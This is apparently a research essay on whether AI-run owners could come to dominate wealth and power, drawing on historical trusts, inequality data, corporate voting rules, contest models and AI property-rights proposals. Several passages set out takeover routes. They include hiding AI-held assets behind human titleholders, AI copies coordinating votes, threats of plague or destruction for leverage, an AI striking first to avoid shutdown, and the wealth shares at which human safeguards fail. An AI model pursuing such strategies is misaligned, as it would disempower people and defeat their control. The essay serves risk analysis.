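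Thellusson was a London merchant banker who made part of his fortune from slavery in the Caribbean. When he died in 1797, he left his widow and children modest legacies and put the rest, about £600,000, in trust. The trustees had to reinvest all the income in land until the nine sons, grandsons and great-grandsons alive or already conceived at his death had all died. The money would then go to the eldest male descendant in each of his three sons' lines.

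According to the Scottish Law Commission's 2009 review of this area of law, lawyers calculated that the trust would grow to more than £19 million at 5% a year for 70 years, and landowners feared that bankers would buy up the countryside and then the House of Lords. The official notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* add that some people thought such a fortune might threaten the power of the Crown.

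They worried too early. The statistician Robert Giffen later estimated that the United Kingdom's wealth in 1865 was about £6.1 billion, so £19 million would have been 0.3% of it. If the trust had then kept growing three percentage points a year faster than everyone else's wealth, it would have needed about another 190 years to own half of the country's wealth.

Lord Loughborough, the Lord Chancellor, ruled in 1799 that the will was lawful, though he called it unkind and illiberal. Within months he introduced a bill to ban similar wills, and it passed by 50 votes to 3. The resulting Accumulations Act of 1800 let trustees reinvest income for only a limited time, usually 21 years after the giver's death or until an heir came of age. At 5% a year, money grows 2.8-fold in 21 years, compared with 30-fold in 70.

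The act didn't apply to people who had already died, so Thellusson's own trust continued. The last of the nine died in 1856, and in 1859 the court divided what was left, little more than £500,000, between two great-grandsons.

Legal fees can't be the main reason Thellusson's estate didn't grow more, though writers have usually blamed the lawyers, with some reason. The family went to court nine months after the funeral, and about 60 years of litigation produced more than 950 court orders and cost some £150,000. But the estate earned about £20,000 a year when Thellusson died, or 3.3% of £600,000. At that rate it would have grown to £4.5 million by 1859 without the fees, and to about £4 million with the fees spread evenly over the period.

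The rest seems to have gone in running costs, poor investments and self-dealing. Seymour and Haggerty (2010), in *Slavery Connections of Brodsworth Hall (1600-c.1830)*, studied the accounts:

- By 1819, taxes, repairs and other costs had taken 64% of the income from Thellusson's own English estates.
- One of his sons ran a plantation in Grenada for the trust and kept all its profits. Its owners owed the trust £83,286, but the plantation sold for £3,000 in 1820.
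- The trustees often paid more than the usual price for farms next to land they already had.

By 1834 the trustees had bought 22,500 acres for £734,000. Land prices had fallen since the wars with Napoleon, but that sum is still hard to reconcile with a final value of half a million pounds. The trust shrank by about 0.3% a year if the lower figure is nearer the truth, or grew by about 0.3% a year if the higher one is.

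One heir, Charles Sabine Thellusson, demolished the family's house at Brodsworth in Yorkshire almost as soon as he inherited it. He built a new one and spent £7,282 on its carpets, curtains and furniture. By the 1930s, according to English Heritage's *History of Brodsworth Hall*, the economic depression and inheritance taxes had left his descendants unable to maintain the house.

### Benjamin Franklin's two funds

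Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia when he died in 1790. The cities were to lend the money at 5% to young married craftsmen starting businesses, and then lend out the repayments. He expected each fund to reach £131,000 after 100 years. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and let the remaining £31,000 grow for another century, to about £4 million.

Vierling (1923), in *The Franklin Trust*, calculated that Boston's fund grew by 4.46% a year in its first century. That was only about half a percentage point below the plan, but it left the fund with $383,000 instead of the $638,000 Franklin had expected. By 1890, Boston's fund was about three times as large as Philadelphia's, according to *The Tale of Two Trusts* (Carosa, 2017), which quotes a Boston banker's explanation that his city had succeeded in "keeping the politicians out". The Christian Science Monitor's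 *Benjamin Franklin bankrolled 200 years of small business loans* lists defaults, graft, incompetence and incomplete records in both cities.

The record-keeping was poor enough to mislead experts. Vierling believed that Philadelphia had spent its £1,000 immediately and never set up a fund, but the city's fund held $2.3 million in 1990. Boston's held more than $4.6 million. *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995) puts their combined value at $6.5 million in 1991, compared with the $36 million Franklin forecast.

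The growth rates below are calculated from these sums, except Vierling's figure for Boston's first century.

| Fund | Period | Planned growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thellusson | 1797–1859 | 5% (his critics' forecast) | −0.3% to 0.3% |
| Franklin, Boston | 1791–1891 | 5% | 4.5% |
| Franklin, Boston | 1894–1990 | 5% | 4.0% |
| Franklin, Philadelphia | 1791–1890 | 5% | about 3.3% |

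Boston's fund roughly kept pace with the American economy in its first century. It fell far behind in its second because the economy grew by about 6% a year in dollars, partly through inflation.

Franklin's instructions also went out of date. By the 1920s large factories had replaced most small workshops and hardly anyone served an apprenticeship, so there were almost none of the borrowers he had in mind. The trustees put Boston's money into policies from a life insurance company instead. Planned spending limited the fund's growth even more. If Boston had not paid out three quarters of the fund in 1894, and the whole had grown at the same 4%, the fund would have held about $19 million by 1990.

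### Private fortunes since 1900

Before the First World War, rich families owned a far larger share of their countries' wealth than any monastery or trust did, even though family members died, divided their fortunes among heirs and spent their money. The figures below are approximate and come from Piketty's 2014 book, in which "Europe" means the average of Britain, France and Sweden.

| Share of wealth owned by the richest 1% | 1910 | 1970s | 2010 |
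|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 64% | 20% | 24% |
| United States | 45% | 28% | 34% |

By the odds formula, the wealth of Europe's richest 1% grew about three percentage points a year more slowly than everyone else's for 65 years. In the United States the difference was a little over one point. Since the 1970s the wealth of the richest 1% has again grown faster than everyone else's in both places, by less than one point a year.

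Splitting up estates had not prevented the earlier concentration. The French Civil Code of 1804 limited how much of an estate parents could leave to whomever they chose, so that children would inherit more equally and great dynasties would not form (Daunton, 2021). For a parent with three children, the limit was a quarter of the estate. A century later, the richest 1% of the French still owned more than half of the country's wealth.

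The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that only violent shocks have ever reduced inequality by much: wars that mobilise whole societies, revolutions, the collapse of states, and plagues. At first sight, the twentieth century fits this well. Bombing destroyed factories and houses, inflation wiped out the value of government bonds, and Russia's revolutionaries refused to repay the French savers who had lent to the tsar.

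Sweden is the obvious difficulty for the view that war reduced concentration, because it stayed out of both world wars and the share of wealth held by its richest 1% still fell from more than half to about a fifth. Scheidel replies that neutral countries also mobilised and raised taxes because of the danger around them. Britain's top rate of tax on estates rose from 8% in 1894 to 80% in 1949. If a fortune passes to heirs every 30 years, an 80% tax reduces its average growth by 5.4 percentage points a year, while an 8% tax reduces it by about 0.3 points. Few families paid the full rate, since they could give property away before they died.

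In *Richer and More Equal* (2024), the Swedish economist Daniel Waldenström argues that the rich lost share mainly because everyone else got richer, by buying homes and building up pensions out of rising wages. Suppose the rich own $60 million of a town's $100 million. If the other residents' wealth grows from $40 million to $240 million, the share of the rich falls from 60% to 20%, even though they still own $60 million. In England and Wales, the proportion of households that owned their homes rose from 23% in 1918 to 58% in 1981.

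Wars probably explain the sudden drops in wealth concentration in countries such as France. They explain much less of the long decline after 1945, when bombing had stopped and wages and home ownership were rising. It is harder to say whether voters would have won such high taxes without the wars. Piketty also suggests that extreme inequality before 1914 created tensions that contributed to the wars. He thinks revolts and crises were necessary to overturn old institutions, but that equality lasted only where people then built new ones, such as progressive taxes and universal suffrage.

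Some of the measured fall in wealth concentration may not have happened. In *Hidden Wealth*, Cummins (2020) follows English families by surname and compares the wealth they declared at death with what they should have inherited, after allowing for taxes and wartime destruction. Some dynasties consistently declared less than expected, presumably because they were hiding wealth from the tax authorities.

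### Which brakes would slow an AI owner

The table gives a judgement on each brake for an AI-run entity that owns property and reinvests nearly all its income.

| Brake | Past example | Effect on an AI owner |
|---|---|---|
| Careless or dishonest managers | Thellusson's trustees | Weaker, because it manages its own money |
| Instructions that go out of date | Franklin's loans to craftsmen | Weaker, if it can change how it invests |
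| Running costs | Thellusson's estates | Strong while it is poor, weak once it is rich |
| Heirs who divide or spend | Brodsworth Hall | None |
| Taxes at death | British estate duty | None, unless legislators tax it at other times |
| Saving by everyone else | Home ownership after 1918 | Works while people earn good wages |
| Limits on buying or reinvesting | Mortmain, the act of 1800 | Works if officials can tell who the owner is |
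| Seizure | Monasteries, waqfs | Works while the state is stronger |

The most important change may be that everyone else could save less. If Waldenström is right, the share of wealth held by the rich fell mostly because other people earned and saved, which didn't require taking wealth from anyone. Full automation would remove most of the wages that make such saving possible.

Poor management is less certain to disappear. Thellusson's trustees and Boston's aldermen managed other people's money, and some of them took what they could. An AI that managed its own fortune would have no trustees who could steal from it, but other AI systems might cheat it, and a human or company might still have to hold legal title to its assets. Its founder's relatives would also have the same reason to sue as Thellusson's children did. In 1752 a Scottish court struck down similar arrangements because they would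 have left the living heirs to "starve" while an estate built up for later generations. Once the relatives had lost their case or died, nobody would have a personal interest in breaking up the fortune.

Laws against particular owners worked best when someone powerful gained from enforcing them. Medieval lords could keep land they caught being transferred to a monastery, and the landowners in Parliament in 1800 were protecting their own position from bankers. Many powerful people might instead profit from AI owners, by selling them land or managing their affairs, and would have a reason to ignore violations. An AI system could also use the medieval trick of leaving the title with a friend. This would turn AI-held wealth into AI-controlled wealth, which is harder to see.

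Whether rulers seized wealth depended most on how strong they were compared with its owners. Henry VIII faced about 9,300 monks and nuns, who had no army and could not move or hide their land. The waqfs could not combine against the sultan. If an AI owned data centres and farms, they would be as easy to find as an abbey, but it could hold shares in many countries and cryptocurrency, which is not located in any country. Copies of one AI system might also find it much easier to act together than waqfs did. A government that relied on AI systems to collect taxes and run its police could not be sure of being able to seize an AI's wealth.

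Governments can act fast enough when a concentration of wealth alarms them. Parliament passed the Accumulations Act in 1800, three years after the death of Thellusson, whose trust had caused the alarm. If AI wealth grew ten percentage points a year faster than other wealth, an AI share of 1% would reach only about 1.3% in three years. It would reach half in 46 years, but the English Crown took 319 years to go from first restricting the monasteries to first seizing their property. The Accumulations Act also exempted Thellusson's own trust, and a similar law would leave the first and largest AI owner untouched.

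### How far the comparison holds

The best-known cases are unrepresentative. Thellusson's trust became famous because of its lawsuits, and Franklin's funds because of his own fame. Funds that collapsed within a few years have mostly left no trace, while some perpetual owners have done very well without attracting much fear. Harvard University received its first large bequest in 1638. After nearly four centuries of donations and investment returns, its endowment is more than $50 billion, which is only about 0.01% of the world's household wealth. But Harvard spends around 5% of its endowment each year, so it is a poor guide to an owner that spends almost nothing.

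People at the time could also misjudge the trend in inequality. Lindert (1986) quotes Giffen's claim that the poor had received almost all the benefit of Britain's growth between 1830 and 1880. A generation later, the economist Alfred Marshall doubted that the very rich still owned as large a share of the nation's wealth as before. Modern estimates suggest that wealth concentration in Britain was close to its historical peak when Marshall was alive.

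Indefinite accumulation has rarely been tested, because Britain and many other countries restricted it by law for two centuries. South Africa never did, and the Scottish Law Commission found no sign that the country had suffered, which suggests that human-run trusts may not come to dominate an economy even when the law lets them accumulate freely. England and Wales have since lifted their limit, and according to HMRC's *Legal background to trusts & estates*, a private trust that took effect after 5 April 2010 can reinvest its income for as long as it lasts. At 5% a year, the oldest of these trusts would have little more than doubled so far.

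## At what share does human wealth stop protecting people?

The share at which human wealth stops protecting people varies by the kind of protection, because each kind depends on something different. In an economy a thousand times larger than today's, people with 1% of all wealth would own ten times as much as everyone owns now. An AI owner with 20% of a company's shares could come close to controlling it if few shareholders vote. Strikes could stop working before AI systems owned anything. These thresholds all assume that AI owners obey property law, but they might stop obeying it once they were strong enough to ignore it.

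### What a small share could buy

The world's household wealth is $570 trillion, or about $70,000 for each of its 8.2 billion people. If total wealth grew a thousandfold and people kept 1% of it, they would have about $700,000 each. The AI systems' much larger share would hardly affect people's ability to buy goods that machines can make in any quantity.

If total wealth grew tenfold, people would need at least 10% of it to remain as rich, on average, as they are today. They would need 1% if it grew a hundredfold and 0.1% if it grew a thousandfold.

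Many people would have far less than the average. If the poorer half of humanity owned 2% of human wealth, they would have about $2,800 each today and $28,000 each in the richer world. Gifts could help them. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay from December 2024, calculates that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to foreigners, their fortunes would have to double 16 times before the gift came to $500,000 for each person on Earth. That would take 16 years if their wealth doubled every year, but about 375 years if it grew by 3% a year.

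Firms serve small markets, so they might still sell to people who made up only 1% of demand. Iceland accounts for about 0.03% of the world's output, and its shops are full of imported goods. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on what happens to people once AI can do their jobs, Drago and Laine (2025) warn that much of the economy could run without human consumers. But a firm that sold only to AI owners would not stop another from selling shoes to people who could pay. The danger is that the first firm might outbid the shoemaker for land and electricity.

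### Land and energy

Some goods will stay scarce no matter how productive machines become. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander expects anything with a fixed supply, including land on Earth, to soar in value if the population grows and spreads into space. If a family's income rose tenfold while rents rose a hundredfold, the same share of its income would rent a tenth of the space.

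Alexander doubts that unequal ownership of such things would do much harm, because he thinks of them mainly as prestige goods. That is reasonable for old paintings but less reassuring for farmland, which people need for food and AI owners might want for solar panels.

Rents would not necessarily rise. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song 2026) models an economy with one good that machines make ever more cheaply and another whose supply is fixed. The rent on the fixed good rises only if total spending on the machine-made good falls. Suppose a household spends $1,000 a year on machine-made goods and their price halves. If it buys 50% more of them, it spends $750 and has $250 more to bid for land. If it buys three times as much, it spends $1,500 and has $500 less for land.

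The machines in this model need no land, so the model leaves out AI owners who want land to put machines on. Those owners could push rents up even if human households did not.

Song also derives a formula for who gets to use the land:

share of land used = (1 − δ) × share of other purchasing power + δ × share of land owned

After buying machine-made goods, everyone spends a fraction δ of their remaining money on land. If δ is one half, people with 1% of the purchasing power that doesn't come from land would use 50.5% of the land if they owned all of it, 25.5% if they owned half and 1% if they owned 1%. People who owned all the land would choose to rent almost half of it to AI owners and spend the rent on other things.

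What people own therefore matters as much as how much they own. A family with a house and a field can refuse to rent them out at any price, while a tenant with the same wealth in shares has to bid against everyone else for housing and food. Even the family could struggle to pay property tax. A 1% tax on a $200,000 plot is $2,000 a year, but if the plot's value rose a hundredfold, the tax would be $200,000.

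Owning whatever is scarce today may not help for long. In Song's simulations, a fixed stock of computing equipment earned almost nothing once it became productive enough, and it kept earning high rents only where computing capacity still limited output. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) notes that landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players, because factories and other new kinds of capital earned far more than farmland. In Britain, though, many aristocrats stayed rich for generations, some of them by leasing land to mines and railways. People in general could likewise lose power long before they stop living comfortably.

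### Company votes

Shareholders' legal powers depend on the size of their stake. The table compares the usual rules for large listed companies in Britain and for American ones registered in Delaware.

| Rule | Britain | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| An owner must disclose its stake | 3% | More than 5% |
| An owner must offer to buy everyone else's shares | 30% | No such rule |
| Votes needed to change the company's basic rules | 75% of votes cast | More than half of all shares |
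| Votes that block such a change | More than 25% of votes cast | Half of all shares |
| An owner can force the last shareholders to sell | 90%, after a takeover offer | 90% |

Ordinary decisions, such as electing directors, depend mainly on the votes cast, so a united owner can win with less than half of the shares. Suppose an AI owner holds 20% of a company and always votes, while thousands of people hold the other 80%. If 30% of those people's shares are voted, they account for 24% of the company, and the AI owner has 20 of every 44 votes cast, or about 45%. It then needs the support of about a tenth of the other votes to win.

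| Other shares that vote | Stake that gives half of the votes cast | Stake that gives a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% | 14% |
| 80% | 44% | 21% |
| 100% | 50% | 25% |

Individual American shareholders vote only about 30% of their shares, but institutions vote most of theirs, so the 80% row is closer to what happens at a typical large company. If people let AI systems cast their votes for them, an AI bloc could reach half the votes without buying any shares.

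AI owners with 1% of the world's wealth, or $5.7 trillion, could also concentrate their money by buying 20% stakes in companies worth a total of $28.5 trillion. Boards would have some defences, such as the "poison pill" that many American companies can adopt. It lets other shareholders buy new shares at a discount if one owner's stake passes a limit, often between 10 and 20%.

Rules that apply above a certain shareholding usually add up the stakes of owners who agree to act together. Copies of one AI system might vote the same way without agreeing to, because they reason alike. If ten copies each held 4% of a British company, each would have to disclose its stake, but it is unclear whether their combined 40% would trigger the takeover offer that the law requires at 30%.

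Voting power in a company does not have to depend on wealth. For example, the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board have no claim on its profits. A similar arrangement could let people control a company even if they owned almost none of it. It could also let an AI system control a company owned entirely by people.

### Contests for political power and physical force

Economists often model political and military struggles as contests in which each side commits resources and the side that commits more is likelier to win. Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, lists battles, election campaigns, industrial disputes and lawsuits among the examples. The best-known formula comes from the economist Gordon Tullock:

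people's chance of winning = H^m ÷ (H^m + A^m)

H is the resources people commit, A is the resources AI owners commit, and m, the contest's decisiveness, measures how strongly it favours the better-equipped side. If people commit 30% of the resources and m is 3, their chance of winning is 30³ ÷ (30³ + 70³), or about 7%.

| People's share of the resources committed | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
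| 10% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 7% |
| 60% | 55% | 60% | 77% |
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 99.9% |

*Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls a contest "rich-rewarding" if m is above 1 and "poor-rewarding" if it is below 1. Technology affects which kind of contest people face. Drago and Laine recount a historical argument that bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, which let them dominate the battlefield. Iron later armed whole infantries and spread power more widely. Autonomous drones could favour whoever owns the most factories.

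Resources can buy influence through evidence as well as through bribes or weapons. Skaperdas et al. (2016) describe lobbying as persuasion, in which each side pays to produce evidence and an audience changes its mind in response. Earlier work by two of them derives contest formulas from this process. An AI owner could therefore win influence legally by funding better research than its opponents.

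With a 60% share of resources, people would have a 77% chance of winning one contest, but only about a 7% chance of winning all of ten separate contests. To have a 90% chance of winning all ten, they would need about an 82% share. Elections are safer than wars in this respect because the loser can usually try again.

The model also treats people as a single side. In practice, some rich people would support AI owners, perhaps because they did business with them. If people owned 60% of the resources and a third of those resources went to the AI owners' side, people's chance would fall from 77% to 23%.

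Tullock's formula may be wrong. Hirshleifer's alternative makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between the two sides' resources, whereas Tullock's uses their ratio. Suppose both formulas give people with 30 tanks a 7% chance against an opponent with 70. If both sides double their forces, Tullock's formula still gives 7%, but Hirshleifer's gives less than 1%. If Hirshleifer's formula is right, the same share of wealth could protect people less and less as total wealth grows.

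Hwang reports no consensus on which formula is better, and compares several using battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) explains why such estimates are hard to get right. For example, a side that expects to lose may commit fewer resources, which makes resources look more decisive than they were. Even a perfect estimate from tank battles would not show how much lobbying money matters, so the 3 in this example is only an illustration.

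### How far money buys policy

Evidence from the United States suggests that money gets politicians' attention more reliably than it changes their decisions. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere and two colleagues reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three quarters of cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect on votes or appeared to have the opposite of the expected effect.

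Being known as a donor does increase access to officials. In an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, an activist group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with local campaigners, all of whom had donated money. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the group revealed the donations as when it didn't.

In a 2014 paper, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with policy on 1,779 questions. When only a fifth of well-off Americans favoured a change, the government adopted it about 18% of the time, compared with 45% when four fifths did. The preferences of average citizens had almost no separate effect. But another team later found that well-off and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90% of these questions, and that where they disagreed, the well-off got their way only 53% of the time. "Well-off" here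 means people at the 90th percentile of income, so we can learn little from these data about billionaires, let alone AI owners.

These studies are consistent with fairly low decisiveness in a democracy where both sides have money and every citizen has one vote. They are a weak guide to what would happen if one side could spend vastly more than the other. The 2024 American federal elections cost about $16 billion, according to OpenSecrets, or 0.003% of the world's household wealth. An AI that owned 0.01% of that wealth could have paid for them three times over. Companies in the United States may spend unlimited amounts on independent political advertising, and a legally valid AI-run company might claim the same right.

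Money may also become more effective. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that it is hard to turn money into results today because the most talented people are hard to identify and often care about other things. Its example is Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin, which started before SpaceX and, according to the essay, was better funded for most of its history, but still fell far behind. A commenter disputes the funding claim, but the general point doesn't depend on it. If anyone could copy the best lawyer or campaign strategist for the price of the computing, a rich owner would no longer need to persuade talented people to work for it.

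### Does influence stay proportional to wealth?

AI systems with 1% of the world's resources might end up with about 1% of the influence over the future. Christiano (2019) gives a reason in *The strategy-stealing assumption*: a group of people with similar resources could copy any plan that an AI system with the wrong goals uses to gain influence. If an AI system got rich by investing in robots, people could tell their own AI systems to do the same, and the people would keep the profits.

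A result by the researcher Jessica Taylor extends the argument to a majority. If we divide the people who own the other 99% into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI system, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the system. People as a whole should therefore get 99% of the influence.

Christiano thinks the assumption is a good enough approximation to reason with, though not strictly true. He lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may not manage to build capable AI systems that do what they want. If every capable system pursued its own goals, a person who used one to get rich would only be helping that system.

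Several other exceptions would let a small AI owner have much more influence than its wealth suggests:

- An AI system that does not need air or crops could threaten to release a plague. People could not copy the threat, because they are the ones who would die.
- An owner of 1% could threaten to destroy everything unless it received half. The majority has far more to lose and can't usefully make the same threat.
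- People spend most of their resources on living. If they devoted a tenth of their wealth to influencing the future and an AI system devoted all of its own, its 1% of the wealth would amount to about 9% of the effort.

The last case has a large effect on the contest model, because the formula counts only the wealth each side commits. If people committed only a tenth of their wealth, they would need about 91% of all wealth for an even chance. With 80% and a decisiveness of 3, their chance would be 6%. In a crisis they could commit more, as countries do in wartime, but they would have to recognise the crisis first.

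In a comment on Christiano's essay, the researcher Wei Dai objects that an AI system that defers to its owner will also defer to her mistakes, and that she may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to want to copy it. Christiano replies that she can ask the AI to make money and keep her in control of the money, without specifying how. This works only if she can still tell whether she is in control.

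People have an advantage besides copying because, as Christiano notes, a majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful, for instance by taxing those who save everything. An AI owner with 1% of all wealth can't do that to everyone else, but one with 60% might be able to.

### Losing bargaining power before AI owns anything

Wealth is only one source of people's influence, and for most people it has never been the main one. Drago and Laine argue that states and companies treat people well largely because they need people's work. A government that depends on income tax gains from building schools. A software company that needs engineers offers high salaries and perks such as laundry service. If strikers can stop the trains, the government has to listen. Once machines do the work, powerful institutions lose these reasons to invest in people, which Drago and Laine call the "intelligence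 curse". This could begin while s is still zero, because humans could own all the machines.

The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poorer citizens and worse governments than their wealth suggests. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor.

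Oman's rulers were not necessarily kinder, since Eibl and Hertog attribute the welfare states of most Gulf monarchies to credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from an automated state, which could detect nearly every plot and send drones against an uprising. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to break the curse. Norway, which was a stable and well-run democracy long before it found oil, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in its national fund.

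Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, call this kind of pessimism perhaps "too fatalistic". Every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose work has little market value, above all the elderly, and Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that would stop this. Rich people pay the taxes that fund these transfers partly because other rich people would enforce the law against anyone who refused.

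Neither comparison fits very well. Pensioners used to work, and today's workers vote for pensions partly because they expect to grow old, so the elderly have allies whom a fully unemployed population would lack. Economists and political scientists still dispute the resource curse. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over two centuries and found that oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Oil states also still need people to run their ministries and armies.

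The claim that people would lose bargaining power is persuasive, since employers have no reason to fear a strike by workers they don't need. It is much less certain that support for them would then disappear. People could still vote, and Alexander thinks it pretty likely that they would choose to tax immortal, idle plutocrats heavily. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats a collapse of democratic and egalitarian institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. The danger is greater outside established democracies, and *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* reports that only about 13% of the world's people live in a liberal democracy.

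As people's work became less important, they would depend more on their wealth for leverage. Workers who own shares or land can still refuse to sell them, even when their work is no longer needed. They would lose another kind of leverage if they stopped being the main source of tax. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If AI systems and people paid the same tax rate on their wealth, AI systems would become the larger source of revenue once they owned more than half of all wealth. If AI systems paid half the rate people did, they would have to own more than two thirds.

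### Where each safeguard could fail

The table gives rough estimates of the AI share of all wealth, s, at which each safeguard could fail. The thresholds for company control assume that AI owners vote together.

| Safeguard | AI share at which it could fail | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes and wage bargaining | 0%, once machines can do the work | Moderate |
| Matching AI owners' spending in a national election | Below 0.01% | High for the sums, low for the effect on results |
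| Shareholder control of a few chosen companies | Below 1% | High |
| Shareholder control of most companies | 23 to 44%, depending on how many others vote | Moderate |
| Political influence in general | About 9% if people commit a tenth of their wealth and AI owners all of theirs, 50% if both commit equally | Low |
| Governments' need for human taxpayers | 50 to 67%, depending on tax rates | Low |
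| The right to remain a shareholder | 90% of a company's shares | High where the law allows forced sales |
| Buying machine-made goods | 99% if total wealth has grown a hundredfold | Moderate, and only for the average person |
| Access to land, food and energy | No fixed share, because it depends on who owns the land and power stations | Low |
| Protection against force | No fixed share, because it depends on who commands the weapons | Low |

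## Would AI owners respect human property?

AI owners might leave human property alone even if people owned very little, because owners who seize other people's property make their own less safe. This argument is strongest if many AI systems of different abilities depend on the same courts and markets. It fails if AI systems can take what people own and still enforce property law among themselves, as some human conquerors did. A drawback is that AI systems have a stake in property law only if they can own things, and once they can, their share of wealth can start to grow.

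### Property as a coordination point

In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Guive Assadi uses the example of Alaska to ask what protects a weak group's property. Alaska is worth roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could take it by amending the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi, who is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories, thinks the other states hold back partly out of concern for Alaskans but mainly out of self-interest. If they took everything in Alaska, owners in Wyoming would wonder whether they were next, and people would have less reason to work and invest.

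On this account, secure property is a coordination point, meaning a rule that people follow because they expect everyone else to follow it. It doesn't require owners to like each other or be equally strong, or AI systems to share human values. Assadi notes that many hunter-gatherers oblige a skilled hunter to hand over his kill, so respect for private property can't be an instinct that AI systems would need to copy. Even an AI system whose only goal was to get paperclips could earn money and buy them, which might be safer for it than a revolution.

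His main evidence for the economic damage expropriation causes is Soviet "War Communism", the seizure of factories, land and grain between 1918 and 1921. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. The world war and the civil war caused some of this decline. The Bolsheviks also took property from almost every kind of owner, so the collapse is weak evidence about a seizure that targeted only one group.

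Assadi names three situations in which his argument would fail:

- One AI system becomes stronger than everyone else combined, so it has no other owners to alarm. This could happen if AI software rapidly improved itself on a fixed number of chips, to which Assadi gives a 5 to 10% chance. He wrote that by January 2026, before METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, so the chance may now be higher.
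- AI systems coordinate so much better than people that they can act as one. Assadi doubts this, because even rational parties fail to agree when they can't prove how strong they are or can't bind themselves to keep a promise.
- AI systems settle on a rule that only AIs may own property. Assadi thinks people would make this more likely by denying rights to every AI system, which would give them all a common cause.

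### Salib and Goldstein's game

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026, Virginia Law Review) makes a similar recommendation based on a different argument. It models people and AI systems as two players in a game. The AI system has goals that conflict with people's, plans strategically and is very roughly as capable as a human, so it might win a fight but isn't certain to.

Under current law, a company gains by switching off an AI system that shares 40% of its goals and running one that shares 80%. Courts and police would back the company. An AI system that foresees this has a reason to strike first, since it can't pursue any goal once someone has switched it off. Each side can attack or leave the other alone:

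| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

The AI system does better by attacking, whatever people do. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they leave it alone, and 1,000 instead of nothing if they attack. People face the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

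Threats of punishment wouldn't deter the AI system from attacking, because it already expects to be switched off. Keeping a promise never to switch it off would be a continuing burden on people, so the AI system would have reason to doubt that they would keep it. A peace treaty would be unenforceable, because no court would remain after a successful attack.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI system could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and either side could sue if the other cheated. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side. Attacking could gain a side 5,000, but an attack happens only once, while trade can continue. After 1,667 deals each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking.

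Peace is still not certain, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack too. Both war and trade are therefore stable outcomes, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. Salib and Goldstein think the law would help by signalling that people intend to trade.

The result also depends on how patient the players are. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just mean more deals were necessary. But if each deal were worth 0.1% less to a player than the one before, even an endless series of deals would be worth only 3,000, and the player would do better to attack. The player would prefer trade only if the discount were below 0.06% per deal. That limit is about 20% a year with one deal a day, but 0.7% a year with one a month. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of contracts, so impatience alone may not be a serious problem. Patient AI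 owners, who would gain the most wealth relative to human savers, would also have the most reason to keep trading.

A fall in the value of trade would be more dangerous. Outside the model, an AI system that attacked would keep what it had already earned, so its choice would depend only on future trade. If the value of each deal fell from 3 to 0.3, the system would have to expect at least another 16,667 deals to stay peaceful.

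Evidence from human conflicts gives the general idea some support. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. In an experiment they describe, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. The people in these studies all had something to offer each other.

### Whether AI systems must need human work

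Salib and Goldstein's argument requires people to have something to sell. People could sell their land and shares, but only once, so in the long run the argument holds only if human labor stays useful.

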